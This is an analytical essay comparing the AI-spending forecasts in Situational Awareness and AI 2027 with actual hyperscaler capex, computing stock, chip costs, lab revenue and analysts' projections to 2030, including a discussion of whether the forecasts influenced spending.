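| Five companies' total capex | 0 and 7 | 1.3 | 11 and 8 | 0.9 |
| Total capex minus $155 billion | −12 and 2 | 1.6 | −7 and 5 | 1.5 |
| World AI investment ($225 billion, then $800–950 billion) | −2 and 7 to 11 | 1.4–1.6 | 8 and 8 to 11 | 1.0–1.1 |
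| AI servers and storage only (IDC) | −5 and −1 | 1.2 | | |

Total capex was 11 months ahead of Aschenbrenner's path in 2024 but only eight months ahead in 2026, so it moved along that path at 0.9 times the forecast pace. The lead came mostly from comparing total capex with a forecast of AI spending. Compared with *AI 2027*, spending has moved faster than forecast on every measure, and it has run ahead of the scenario on all of them except servers and storage, where it is about on schedule.

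An error measured in time looks smaller when the forecast rises steeply. Actual capex is 36 per cent above *AI 2027*'s figure for 2026, but the scenario's spending reaches that level only seven months later because it rises by 67 per cent over the following year. Spending that followed the 2020–2023 trend would have taken another seven and a half years to reach Vanguard's $777 billion. A forecast that repeats the previous year's growth is also about seven months late, so *AI 2027* does no better than that simple rule on this measure either.

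### Published audits

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated a pace multiplier for each of 15 predictions, grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories. The result was between 0.58 and 0.66, and the project used 0.65 as its headline figure. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run.

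Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the predictions individually gave those seven more weight and raised the overall pace to 0.75, or 0.84 using the median. The project preferred the lower figure of 0.65 because it was less sure about how capable AI would become with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there would be. That choice is sensible for judging progress towards advanced AI, but it means that 0.65 does not measure how accurate the spending forecast was.

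The result of a comparison depends as much on the choice of forecast path as on the choice of average. The project compared two versions of its own forecast with the length of coding tasks that AI can finish. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from its April 2025 model, but 0.66 times the pace of the path on its original graph, which contained an error. Dean's spending table gives a single total for each year, so it doesn't require choosing a path.

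In August 2026 the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and put the pace at 0.7 to 0.9, with 0.75 as its usual figure. The rise from 0.65 does not necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the project had dropped its predictions about computing power in late 2025 and test scores in mid-2025. It also left out the largest Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. The project was grading its own forecasts and so had an interest in the result, but both grades were unfavourable overall, and it published spreadsheets showing how it reached them.

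Neither post discusses capex as a separate prediction. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the August post, mentions it only when Brendan Halstead, one of its three writers, says his expectations for AI capex are "more bullish than they were in December". The project's forecasting model still used data from December.

A June 2025 review of *Situational Awareness* compared the four largest companies' announced budgets, about $320 billion in total, with the $300 billion that doubling implies for 2025, and concluded that investment was on schedule. But the budgets also covered warehouses and ordinary servers, which together cost far more than the $20 billion difference, so the review could not show that AI spending alone was on schedule.

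A March 2026 review, which used Claude for research and Gemini to criticise the results, judged AI revenue to be the essay's clearest miss. A June 2026 review graded eight predictions and found that capex had exceeded the forecast. Like the March review, it relied heavily on Claude for evidence, and it took its view of computing power from the 2025 review. The three reviews are useful checks, but they are not fully independent of one another.

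### Whether the forecasts helped cause the spending

A forecast can come true because people act on it. If executives read that their rivals would soon spend hundreds of billions of dollars and raised their own budgets in response, the spending figures could be accurate even if the forecasters had no special insight. The figures would then be poor evidence for the rest of a scenario, because predictions about what models can do don't come true just because executives believe them.

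The two works could have influenced only some of the companies' spending. Microsoft increased its capital spending by 45 per cent in 2023, before either work existed. The four largest companies had announced their 2025 budgets before *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. *Situational Awareness* could have influenced the budgets for 2025 and 2026, and *AI 2027* mainly those for 2026.

Aschenbrenner also started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, to bet on the ideas in his essay of the same name. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the fund's February filings showed about $5.5 billion of exposure to American shares. *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* (NDTV) reports that its assets had peaked at $45 billion by July. Another account puts them at just over $20 billion, perhaps because the higher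 figure includes borrowed money.

Even $45 billion is less than 6 per cent of what the five companies expect to spend in 2026, and very little of it could have paid for their data centres. When a fund buys listed shares, the money normally goes to the previous shareholder. A company benefits only if the purchase raises its share price and the company then sells new shares or borrows more cheaply. None of the five is among the holdings that Goldman lists, which include a maker of fuel cells, the cloud company CoreWeave and former bitcoin miners with large power supplies.

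The fund's stake in Anthropic is a more direct link, because a private company can spend investors' money on computing power rented from Amazon and Google. The stake was worth about $5 billion in July, according to 李's *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*, a Chinese account of the Financial Times' reporting. If Anthropic had received all of that and spent it on computing, that spending would equal about 0.6 per cent of the five companies' capex for the year. The fund probably paid less, since part of the $5 billion may come from a rise in Anthropic's value.

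The fund's troubles that month provide a rough test of whether it was important to the boom. AI shares fell, the fund's banks demanded more collateral for its loans, and it sold about $16 billion of listed shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. It lost 65 per cent over the quarter (Hedgeweek, *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, 2026). The four largest companies' combined guidance barely fell between July and October, and it would probably have fallen further if the fund had been important. The test is weak because companies commit to chips and buildings well in advance, so their budgets for 2027 will be more informative.

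The fund's returns are also a poor measure of forecasting skill. The Decoder reported that the fund gained 439 per cent in the first half of 2026, and *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reported that it was still up 88.5 per cent for the year to September after its losses. Borrowing magnified both the gains and the losses. An investor can be right about capex and still lose money by paying too much for shares or borrowing too much to buy them.

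The essay may have persuaded companies to spend more, and this is harder to rule out than an effect from the fund's money. Fortune (2025) described belief in AGI as one of the most powerful forces in the AI economy. Aschenbrenner held private talks with technology executives, and one of his fund's first backers, Daniel Gross, now helps lead Meta's AI infrastructure team. If the essay had a large effect through those contacts, it would probably show at Meta. But Meta's guidance for 2026 is 87–101 per cent above its 2025 spending, a smaller increase than at Alphabet, whose guidance is 114–125 per cent higher, or Oracle, whose total is set to rise by about 140 per cent. Gross may also have backed the fund because he already agreed with its ideas.

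The writers and the companies could have been responding to the same evidence. AI models improved as developers used more computing power, customers wanted more of it than the companies could supply, and anyone following the industry closely could see both. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until April 2024, so he may have known more than most about what the laboratories wanted to build. If so, his forecast would reflect good information, which is useful but may not help much with questions on which nobody has inside knowledge.

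Board papers, emails or testimony could show whether executives used either forecast when they set a budget. The most convincing evidence would be a budget that rose soon after an executive read one of the forecasts, with no new customer contract or price increase to explain it. Companies have given investors more ordinary reasons for their spending, such as higher component prices. Without better evidence, it is reasonable to assume that the forecasts had little effect on spending.

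## Whether the money bought what the scenarios said it would

A forecast can be right about how much companies spend but wrong about what the money buys. In both scenarios, companies spend on computing power, which makes AI systems more capable, and sales of those systems justify the next round of spending. In *AI 2027*, a few laboratories also come to use much of the world's computing power. Readers can check each step separately.

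### How much computing power the world bought

Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running by then if installation took one quarter, or about 12 million if it took two.

More recent data suggest that growth has continued at a similar pace. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. The 2026 figures below assume that this growth lasts until December. All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

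| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's world stock | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 |
| Chips sold to date | 1.6 | 6.7 | 20 | 49–53 |
| Chips running | | | 12–16 | 31–42 |

Dean's figure for 2025 falls between the number of chips sold and the number running, and his figure for 2026 is near the top of the range for chips running. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the data, since most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5x in either direction from the central estimate.

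The starting points differ more. The 1.6 million for 2023 is the sum of the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which exclude chips sold before 2022 and cover only Nvidia and Google until 2024. But Dean's estimate for sales during 2023 alone is also higher, at 2 million compared with Epoch's 1.3 million. Their estimates for Nvidia are close, at 1.2 million from Dean and 1.1 million from Epoch. Dean attributed another 0.8 million to other chipmakers, mostly Google, while Epoch's estimate for Google is about 0.2 million.

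The world therefore seems to have started with less computing power than Dean thought and added it faster. He expected the total to slightly more than double in 2025, but it roughly tripled.

### More computing power at a higher cost

Higher spending can reflect more computing power or a higher price per unit. The next table shows worldwide AI spending per unit of computing power sold each year, using UBS's figures for 2024 and 2025 and the range of $800–950 billion for data centres in 2026.

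| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power added, Dean (millions of H100-equivalents) | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| Computing power added, from Epoch AI's data | 5 | 13 | 29–33 |
| Spending per H100-equivalent, Dean | $54,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 |
| Spending per H100-equivalent, from outside estimates | $46,000 | $32,000 | $24,000–33,000 |

In 2025 the world bought about a fifth more computing power than Dean forecast, at a lower cost per unit. In 2026 it is on course to buy about a quarter more than he forecast, but probably at a higher cost per unit. At the midpoints, the unit cost is about $28,000, which is 18 per cent above his figure. Slightly more than half of the 2026 spending above his forecast is therefore for extra computing power, and the rest is due to the higher unit cost. The $28,000 is probably somewhat too high, because some of the buildings going up in 2026 will hold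 chips that companies buy in 2027.

Memory also affects the cost per H100-equivalent. This unit measures only how many operations a chip can perform, so extra memory makes a chip more expensive without adding any units. Nvidia's H200, for example, performs about as many operations as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Epoch AI estimates that the extra memory adds about $1,000 to the production cost. If Nvidia's gross margin is 75 per cent, that adds about $4,000 to the price.

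Epoch estimates that a B200 in its usual server configuration costs $33,000–42,000, and that its successor, the B300, costs $38,000–49,000, mainly because it has about 100 gigabytes more memory. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, the price per H100-equivalent also rose when buyers moved to the newer chip, from about $15,000 to $17,000. Both were still much cheaper by this measure than the H100, which cost $22,000–30,000 in 2025.

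Memory prices then rose in 2026. Goldman Sachs' and Amazon's figures imply that higher component prices account for 4–10 per cent of the five companies' capex that year. Without the price rises, the $28,000 unit cost would be about $25,000–27,000, much closer to Dean's forecast.

Extra memory is useful, though, because a model working through a long task has to store a lot of information, and memory can limit its speed more than raw computing power does. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6x. For running agents, buyers got more for their money than the cost per H100-equivalent suggests.

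The average cost also depends on who is buying. In late 2024 Google paid its suppliers about $4,100 for a chip equivalent to 0.93 H100s, while Nvidia charged about $25,000 for an H100. Google's price excludes its own design work, and neither price includes the server or the building. Even so, Dean estimated that Google spent $22,000 on AI servers per H100-equivalent in 2024, compared with $36,000–39,000 at the other large buyers. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to about 2 million H100-equivalents. This increase should lower the average cost.

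Dean expected the total cost of ownership per H100-equivalent to fall from $20,000 in 2026 to $15,000 in 2027, when he thought Nvidia's Rubin chips would be in wide use. He expected the chips to enter mass production in late 2026. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia has begun shipping them but had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July.

### Revenue and the $100 billion milestone

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner extended OpenAI's early growth to estimate that a large technology company would reach an AI revenue run rate of $100 billion in mid-2026. That date was a little early even on his own assumptions. He supposed that the run rate would reach $10 billion in early 2025 and keep doubling every six months. Growing tenfold at that pace takes 20 months, so the run rate would reach $100 billion in about September 2026. Starting from OpenAI's reported $2 billion in February 2024 gives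 December 2026.

The next table compares that doubling trend with the highest available run-rate figure for any AI laboratory, in billions of dollars.

| | Doubling every six months from $2 billion | Highest run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 25 | up to 21 (OpenAI) |
| March 2026 | 36 | 30 (Anthropic) |
| May 2026 | 45 | nearly 45 (Anthropic) |
| July 2026 | 57 | 60, rumoured (Anthropic) |

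The OpenAI figure is the three laboratories' combined $30.4 billion minus Anthropic's $9 billion, so it includes xAI's revenue. The Anthropic figures for March and May come from Epoch AI, and Cahn cited the rumour about July.

By the summer of 2026, the leading laboratory's revenue was close to a trend that Aschenbrenner had called naive. The comparison favors him because it switches from OpenAI to Anthropic once Anthropic is ahead, and nobody in 2024 could have known which laboratory to follow. But he was asking when any one company would reach the milestone, so using the highest figure is reasonable.

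But he had in mind companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, whose AI revenue is harder to measure. Accounting rules do not require Microsoft, Alphabet or Amazon to report it separately, and the companies could define it in several ways. Google Cloud, for example, sells businesses access to its own Gemini models and also rents chips to Anthropic. Adding the cloud companies' AI revenue to the laboratories' would count some money twice, because laboratories use their customers' payments to pay their cloud bills.

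The laboratories' computing bills still give a rough idea of how much the cloud companies earn from them. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Anthropic was reportedly spending about $6 billion a quarter by the spring, or $24 billion a year. They divide this combined $74 billion among Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and xAI. To reach $100 billion, a supplier would have needed to earn most of it from other customers and products. In December 2025, Cahn estimated the whole industry's AI revenue at only tens of billions of dollars a year, so it is unlikely that any large technology company reached the milestone by mid-2026.

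The large technology companies raised their spending earlier than Aschenbrenner's explanation implied. He thought they would each invest "many hundreds of billions" in more AI once one of them reached $100 billion of AI revenue. Amazon and Alphabet are each spending around $200 billion in 2026, although apparently none of the large technology companies has reached that revenue.

He had said that investment would outpace revenue for as long as each round kept paying off. It has in dollars, but revenue has grown faster in percentage terms. Worldwide AI spending was about 35 times the combined year-end revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in 2024, and about 14 times in 2025. If Anthropic's rumoured run rate for July is correct and the other two companies' sales have not fallen since late 2025, the ratio for 2026 is at most about 11.

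This ratio makes the shortfall look worse than it is, because much of the hardware was not meant for these laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that the three used only 20 to 30 per cent of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Google says about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. By outside estimates, Meta was using about half of its AI chips in mid-2025 for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. If those systems increase advertising sales, Meta records the gain as advertising revenue, so it is not counted in totals for AI sales.

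Demand for AI services also seems to exceed the supply of computing power. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. Companies that cannot serve all their customers have a good reason to build, whether or not their revenue yet matches their spending. But a shortage shows only that customers want more computing power than is available at today's prices, and those prices may not cover the full cost of the data centres.

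When investment is this far ahead of revenue, total spending mainly reflects what executives expect and can finance. Checking whether AI is earning what a scenario predicted requires revenue figures, which are much less complete than those for capital spending.

### Bills and revenue at the leading laboratory

*AI 2027* gives yearly costs and revenue for its fictional leading laboratory, OpenBrain. OpenAI's computing bills are the closest match to OpenBrain's, but Anthropic's revenue grew faster than OpenAI's in 2026.

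| | OpenBrain | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute bill, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion | about $7 billion |
| Compute bill, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion (planned) | $24 billion a year at the spring rate |
| Revenue, 2025 | $14 billion | about $12 billion | |
| Revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | | about $44 billion |
| H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.7 million | 1.2 million |

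Both revenue estimates come from run rates. The $12 billion for OpenAI, which again includes xAI, assumes steady growth between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Anthropic's $44 billion assumes that the rumoured July rate is correct and that its sales then stop growing, so the true total could well be higher.

These are close matches, especially for 2025, when the scenario's compute bill was the same as OpenAI's. The scenario's bill for 2026 was a fifth lower than OpenAI's plan. Higher rental prices could account for most of that gap, since after a 30 per cent rise, $50 billion buys what about $38 billion bought before. But OpenAI rents much of its capacity under long contracts, so the increase probably affected only part of its bill.

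The same $16 billion seems to have bought OpenAI less computing power than OpenBrain had. OpenAI has disclosed data-centre capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts such figures into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling several months earlier and the power that each type needs once installed, as its *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. This gives 1.7 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of about 1.3 to 2.2 million. The 2.5 million in *AI 2027* is above that range.

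Part of the gap may come from how OpenAI's total is defined. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on machines that OpenAI does not control. Counting those machines would raise OpenAI's total by about 25 per cent, to 2.2 million, or at most by 50 per cent, to 2.6 million.

The scenario has also been right so far in predicting that the leading laboratories would take a growing share of the world's computing power. Dean expected OpenAI's share to rise from 5 per cent at the end of 2024 to 20 per cent at the end of 2027, if it stayed in the lead. OpenAI's share had reached 10 to 15 per cent by the end of 2025. Dean forecast that the leading laboratory would use about 10 gigawatts in December 2027, and OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

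OpenAI's lead in compute was small, though. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the uncertainty is large enough that DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has both the largest compute bill and the strongest sales, whereas in 2026 different companies led in each. This matters because the plot depends partly on how far ahead the leader is.

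The largest single sites are also close to schedule. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to have about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 1 million in 2026. xAI's Colossus 1 had about 100,000 in September 2024, and the record for the largest AI data centre has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The record was 300,000 in June 2025, so at that rate it would have passed 1 million around July 2026. Epoch AI reports that the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, reached about 700,000 at a cost of $35 billion. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, the same as Aschenbrenner's prices imply. By November 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2, where xAI had been aiming for 1.4 million. But a large data centre is not always a single training cluster, and xAI agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic.

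### Why spending says little about dates

Companies got roughly as much computing power for their money as *AI 2027* expected, and the leading laboratories' bills and revenue were close to its figures. Aschenbrenner's revenue milestone was late, but companies spent heavily without waiting for it. These results don't show how soon AI will be able to do most intellectual work, because that also depends on what the laboratories do with their computing power and how much they gain from it.

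In *AI 2027*, the leading laboratory shifts computing power from customers to research. By 2027 it uses only about 20 per cent to serve customers, and the rest goes to training runs, experiments, producing training data and running AI researchers. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction between 2024 and 2025, when research's share of its computing power fell to about half and the other half served customers. With a $50 billion computing bill, an even split would leave $25 billion for research, while *AI 2027*'s proportions for 2027 would leave $40 billion.

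The split may change again. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. The scenario describes this kind of internal use, but it may still be a small part of the total despite its growth.

A match between forecast and actual spending would not be strong evidence that advanced AI will arrive early, because there is little reason to think companies would have spent much less if it were further off. AMD forecast a similar level of investment for 2027 without assuming that AGI was near, and Covello expected the boom to continue while doubting that it would be profitable. Chatbots, coding tools and better-targeted advertising could justify a lot of data centres even if AGI took another 20 years.

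High spending is weaker evidence for the scenarios than a collapse would have been against them. Both scenarios need enormous amounts of computing power within a few years, so a collapse would have made their dates very hard to meet. High spending keeps those dates possible, but progress can still fall behind. In August 2026, when spending was already ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project estimated overall progress at 0.7 to 0.9 of the scenario's pace.

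## Whether the spending paths hold after 2026

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both project that AI spending will reach about $1 trillion in 2027, and analysts now expect the five companies alone to spend about $1.1 trillion that year. The forecasts diverge in 2028. Spending in *Situational Awareness* keeps doubling until 2030, while analysts expect the companies' spending to level off.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total, 2026 to 2030 |
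|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | over 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 (filled in) | 8,000 | 15,500 |
| *AI 2027* | 1,000 | none | none | none | |
| Consensus, from Vanguard | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 5,400 |

In a second consensus forecast, reported by S&P Global, analysts expect the five companies to spend another $5.3 trillion by 2030, almost the same total as in Vanguard's series. They also expect the companies' share of all capital spending in the S&P 500 to reach 52 per cent by 2028, up from 30 per cent in 2025.

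In Goldman Sachs' baseline, which is a little higher than the consensus, Lee and Greenbaum put worldwide AI spending at about $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031, rising from $765 billion a year to $1.6 trillion. Aschenbrenner projects that the world will spend more than $7.6 trillion in 2030 alone. The baseline starts from analysts' estimates of Nvidia's sales, so it is not independent evidence about demand. It also depends on how long chips last. Owners have to replace the chips bought in 2026 by 2030 if chips last four years, but not until after 2031 if they last six.

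*AI 2027* gives no totals after 2027, but Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25x a year from then on. If spending grew at that rate from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $1.25 trillion in 2028 and about $2 trillion in 2030. Dean did not make this rough extension, which assumes that AI does not speed up factory construction. The resulting path is much closer to the consensus than to Aschenbrenner's.

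### Different totals behind the same $1 trillion

The scenarios' and analysts' figures for 2027 agree partly by coincidence, because they are forecasts of different totals. Recent forecasts for 2027 vary widely depending on what they include.

| | What it covers | 2027, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter, June | The five companies | 1,090 |
| Morgan Stanley, July | The four and SpaceX | 1,200 |
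| Goldman Sachs strategists, September | The five companies | 1,200 |
| TrendForce, October | The five and four Chinese companies | over 1,500 |
| Goldman Sachs economists, November | Worldwide AI investment | 1,800 |

The Morgan Stanley figure comes from TMTPost's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍*, the strategists' figure from Eastmoney's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026), and TrendForce's from Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* that S&P Global Ratings has a similar view of the five companies and SpaceX.

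The last row, at $1.8 trillion, is the closest in scope to the scenarios. It is 80 per cent above their figure for 2027 and only 10 per cent below Aschenbrenner's figure for 2028. Some of the $1.8 trillion is probably for chip factories. If data centres keep the share of the total they seem to have in 2026, they would account for $1.3–1.55 trillion.

If the five companies account for 71 per cent of worldwide AI spending, and AI takes up 80 to 90 per cent of their capex, Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion for 2027 implies that they spend $790–890 billion that year, roughly what they are already spending in 2026. His $2 trillion for 2028 implies $1.6–1.8 trillion, which is 30 to 50 per cent above the consensus. His path therefore faces a much harder test in 2028 than in 2027.

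### Plans, contracts and backlog

The companies have already told investors to expect higher spending. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon as planning to spend "meaningfully more in 2027" and Alphabet as expecting a significant increase. He thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion unless the industry deliberately slows down. That would be a rise of about 37 per cent from their 2026 guidance, half their current growth rate.

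A shortage of capacity is part of the reason. Kindig reports that Amazon does not expect to meet all the demand for its cloud services in 2026 or 2027, and that customers have begun reserving capacity for 2028. The company plans to double its 2025 data-centre power by the end of 2027. It also told investors that AWS could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028.

Contracts are stronger evidence of future spending than plans because they are costly to break. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. The purchase commitments equal more than four and a half years of capex at its 2026 rate. But they also cover energy and goods for resale, and they run over several years, so although they make a sudden collapse in spending less likely, they don't show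 that spending will grow.

Microsoft's commitments for leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. The leases start at various dates up to fiscal 2031. Some of this money may never appear in Microsoft's capex, because the longer useful lives it adopted for buildings in July turn some finance leases into operating leases.

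Customers have made commitments too. In the spring of 2026, Google Cloud had a backlog of nearly $460 billion and expected a little over half of it to become revenue within two years, according to Particle.news' *Wall Street Lifts AI Capex Outlook to $1 Trillion*. That is at least $115 billion a year, compared with $20 billion in its latest quarter. But much of this kind of demand comes from a few customers, which makes it risky. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on promises by OpenAI and Anthropic to use 7 gigawatts of its chips, and both labs would need much more revenue or outside funding to keep those promises.

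Spending on this scale would have precedents relative to the size of the economy until at least 2028. Goldman Sachs says investment in earlier widely used technologies peaked at 2 to 5 per cent of GDP, and in August it expected AI investment in the United States to reach 2.8 per cent in 2028. If the United States keeps its current 57 per cent share of the world total, its part of the $2 trillion Aschenbrenner projects for that year would be about 3.4 per cent of American GDP. On his path, the US share would exceed the historical range in 2029, at between 6 and 7 per cent of GDP.

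### Cash and debt

The best argument for a plateau is that the companies are running out of spare cash. The four had free cash flow of $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European Commission fine and the cost of building up stocks of its chips for sale. Chittum reports that Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion over the year to September, so the other three together still had about $105 billion.

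The four companies' free cash flow plus capex, a rough measure of the cash their businesses bring in, was about $705 billion in the year to September 2026, up 23 per cent from $575 billion the year before. (Both figures are slightly too high because capex here includes finance leases.) Capex rose by about 76 per cent over the same period. If the cash coming in grew by another 23 per cent, it would reach about $865 billion, and capex of $1 trillion would exceed it by around $135 billion.

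Companies of this size can borrow that much, but the gap would be far larger on Aschenbrenner's path. With another year of the same growth, the four would bring in a little over $1 trillion in cash in 2028, when his path implies capex of $1.6–1.8 trillion for the five. Unless AI revenue grew much faster than their cash has so far, they would have to raise more than $500 billion that year.

An analyst at Arete, an equity research firm, expects a similar shortfall but over a longer period. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports the analyst's forecast that the four companies will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. The $1.8 trillion looks too low if it includes 2026, because guidance for that year and the August consensus for 2027 already total almost $1.7 trillion. It is close to the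 consensus if it covers only 2027 and 2028.

IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) reports that by the end of 2025 the large cloud companies had begun borrowing to help fund their capital spending, though it still describes their balance sheets as very strong. Oracle has less cash to draw on, and in February 2026 it announced a $50 billion financing programme for its next year of building.

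Shareholders could also force a slowdown. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day after its October results, and Amazon's fell about 7 per cent. Both companies had missed forecasts for revenue and earnings, so capital spending was not the only cause. Microsoft's shares rose about 4 per cent after a quarter in which its cloud business grew quickly and it spent less than analysts had predicted. Depreciation on the machines bought in 2026 will also reduce earnings for years.

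Goldman Sachs' strategists estimate that the five companies need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue over the next few years to break even. That is five times the run rate rumoured for Anthropic in July.

Computing power would keep growing even if spending levelled off. If computing power per dollar keeps improving by 35 per cent a year, $1.2 trillion would buy about 1.8 times as much in 2030 as in 2028.

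### How much weight to give the flat consensus

Analysts have usually forecast that spending would level off in distant years, then raised those forecasts as the years came closer. According to AllMind AI's *AI spending expected to top $1 trillion in 2 years*, the consensus for 2028 was about $1.03 trillion when Nvidia's managers predicted that AI infrastructure spending would reach $3–4 trillion a year by the end of the decade. In Vanguard's series, the 2028 consensus is about $1.2 trillion. TrendForce has raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50 per cent to 60 per cent. Goldman Sachs' August figures implied worldwide AI investment of roughly $1.5 trillion in 2027, and by November its estimate was $1.8 trillion.

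If the consensus for 2028 is too low by 33 per cent, the usual error before the boom, the five companies will spend about $1.6 trillion that year, enough to reach the bottom of the range that Aschenbrenner's path implies. If it is as far off as the September 2024 consensus was for 2026, they will spend about $3 trillion. Errors like these should not be extrapolated for long, though, because cash limits matter much more at $1 trillion than they did at $250 billion.

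Goldman Sachs expects spending growth to peak in 2027, with spending still rising afterward (*Goldman Sachs sieht KI-Investitionstempo 2027 am Gipfel* (2026)). Morgan Stanley also forecasts slower growth after 2027, with spending rising from $1.2 trillion that year to $1.4 trillion in 2028. Growth that slows gradually from here is more plausible than spending that stays flat at $1.2 trillion or doubles three more times.

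Almost nobody else forecasts spending close to Aschenbrenner's $8 trillion for 2030. AMD's forecast converts to about $2.5 trillion, and Nvidia, which profits when customers expect a long boom, predicts at most $4 trillion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029", which is compatible with Aschenbrenner's path but also with much lower spending.

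### What the spending implies about expected profits

Wachter and Wachter infer from capital spending what executives must believe about AI. They assume that the companies invest to maximise their value and that the last dollar invested just breaks even. They also assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that investors require a 15 per cent return. Each dollar of equipment must therefore bring in 40 cents a year, 25 to cover the equipment's lost value and 15 for investors.

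They treat the five companies' $155 billion of capex in 2022 as replacement spending. If that replaced a quarter of the equipment, the companies owned $620 billion worth. From 2024 to 2027, on the paper's figures, they will spend $2,452 billion. Suppose they wanted to multiply their equipment by *M* straight away and then maintain it for three years. The cost, in billions of dollars, would be:

155 + 620(*M* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620*M* = 2,452

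The first term covers replacing the old equipment, the second covers the expansion, and the third covers maintaining the larger stock. Solving for *M* gives about 2.7. In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity, so executives must believe that AI has made their businesses about 2.7 times as productive.

Under the same assumptions, the equipment would be worth about $1.67 trillion and would have to earn about $670 billion a year in profit before depreciation, or 40 cents for each dollar of equipment, compared with about $250 billion before the boom. The increase of $420 billion is higher than Goldman Sachs' break-even revenue of $300 billion, partly because Wachter and Wachter require a high return and assume a short life for the equipment.

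The result is fairly stable when the inputs change. *M* is about 2.85 with current guidance for 2026, the $1.1 trillion consensus for 2027 and the higher totals that include finance leases. If spending in 2027 stayed at the paper's 2026 figure of $755 billion, *M* would be about 2.4. The method gives 2.0 for Amazon, 3.1 for Alphabet and 6.1 for Oracle when applied to each company separately; Oracle started from a very low base.

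Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that whether executives are right is a separate question. The spending could be a bubble. The companies could also be in a race where each invests as if it will win most of the market, in which case their combined spending is more than any consistent set of beliefs would justify. If Covello is right that they spend because they fear being left behind, capex would also not track expected profit.

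The paper assumes a 50 per cent chance of another productivity jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| | Further jumps | Probability | AI investment each year after 2030, billions | Extra GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | $441 | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | $1,186 | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | $3,192 | 58% |

Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 per cent figure because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump happens. They did not estimate it from data, so the probabilities in the table are not evidence for any of the three outcomes.

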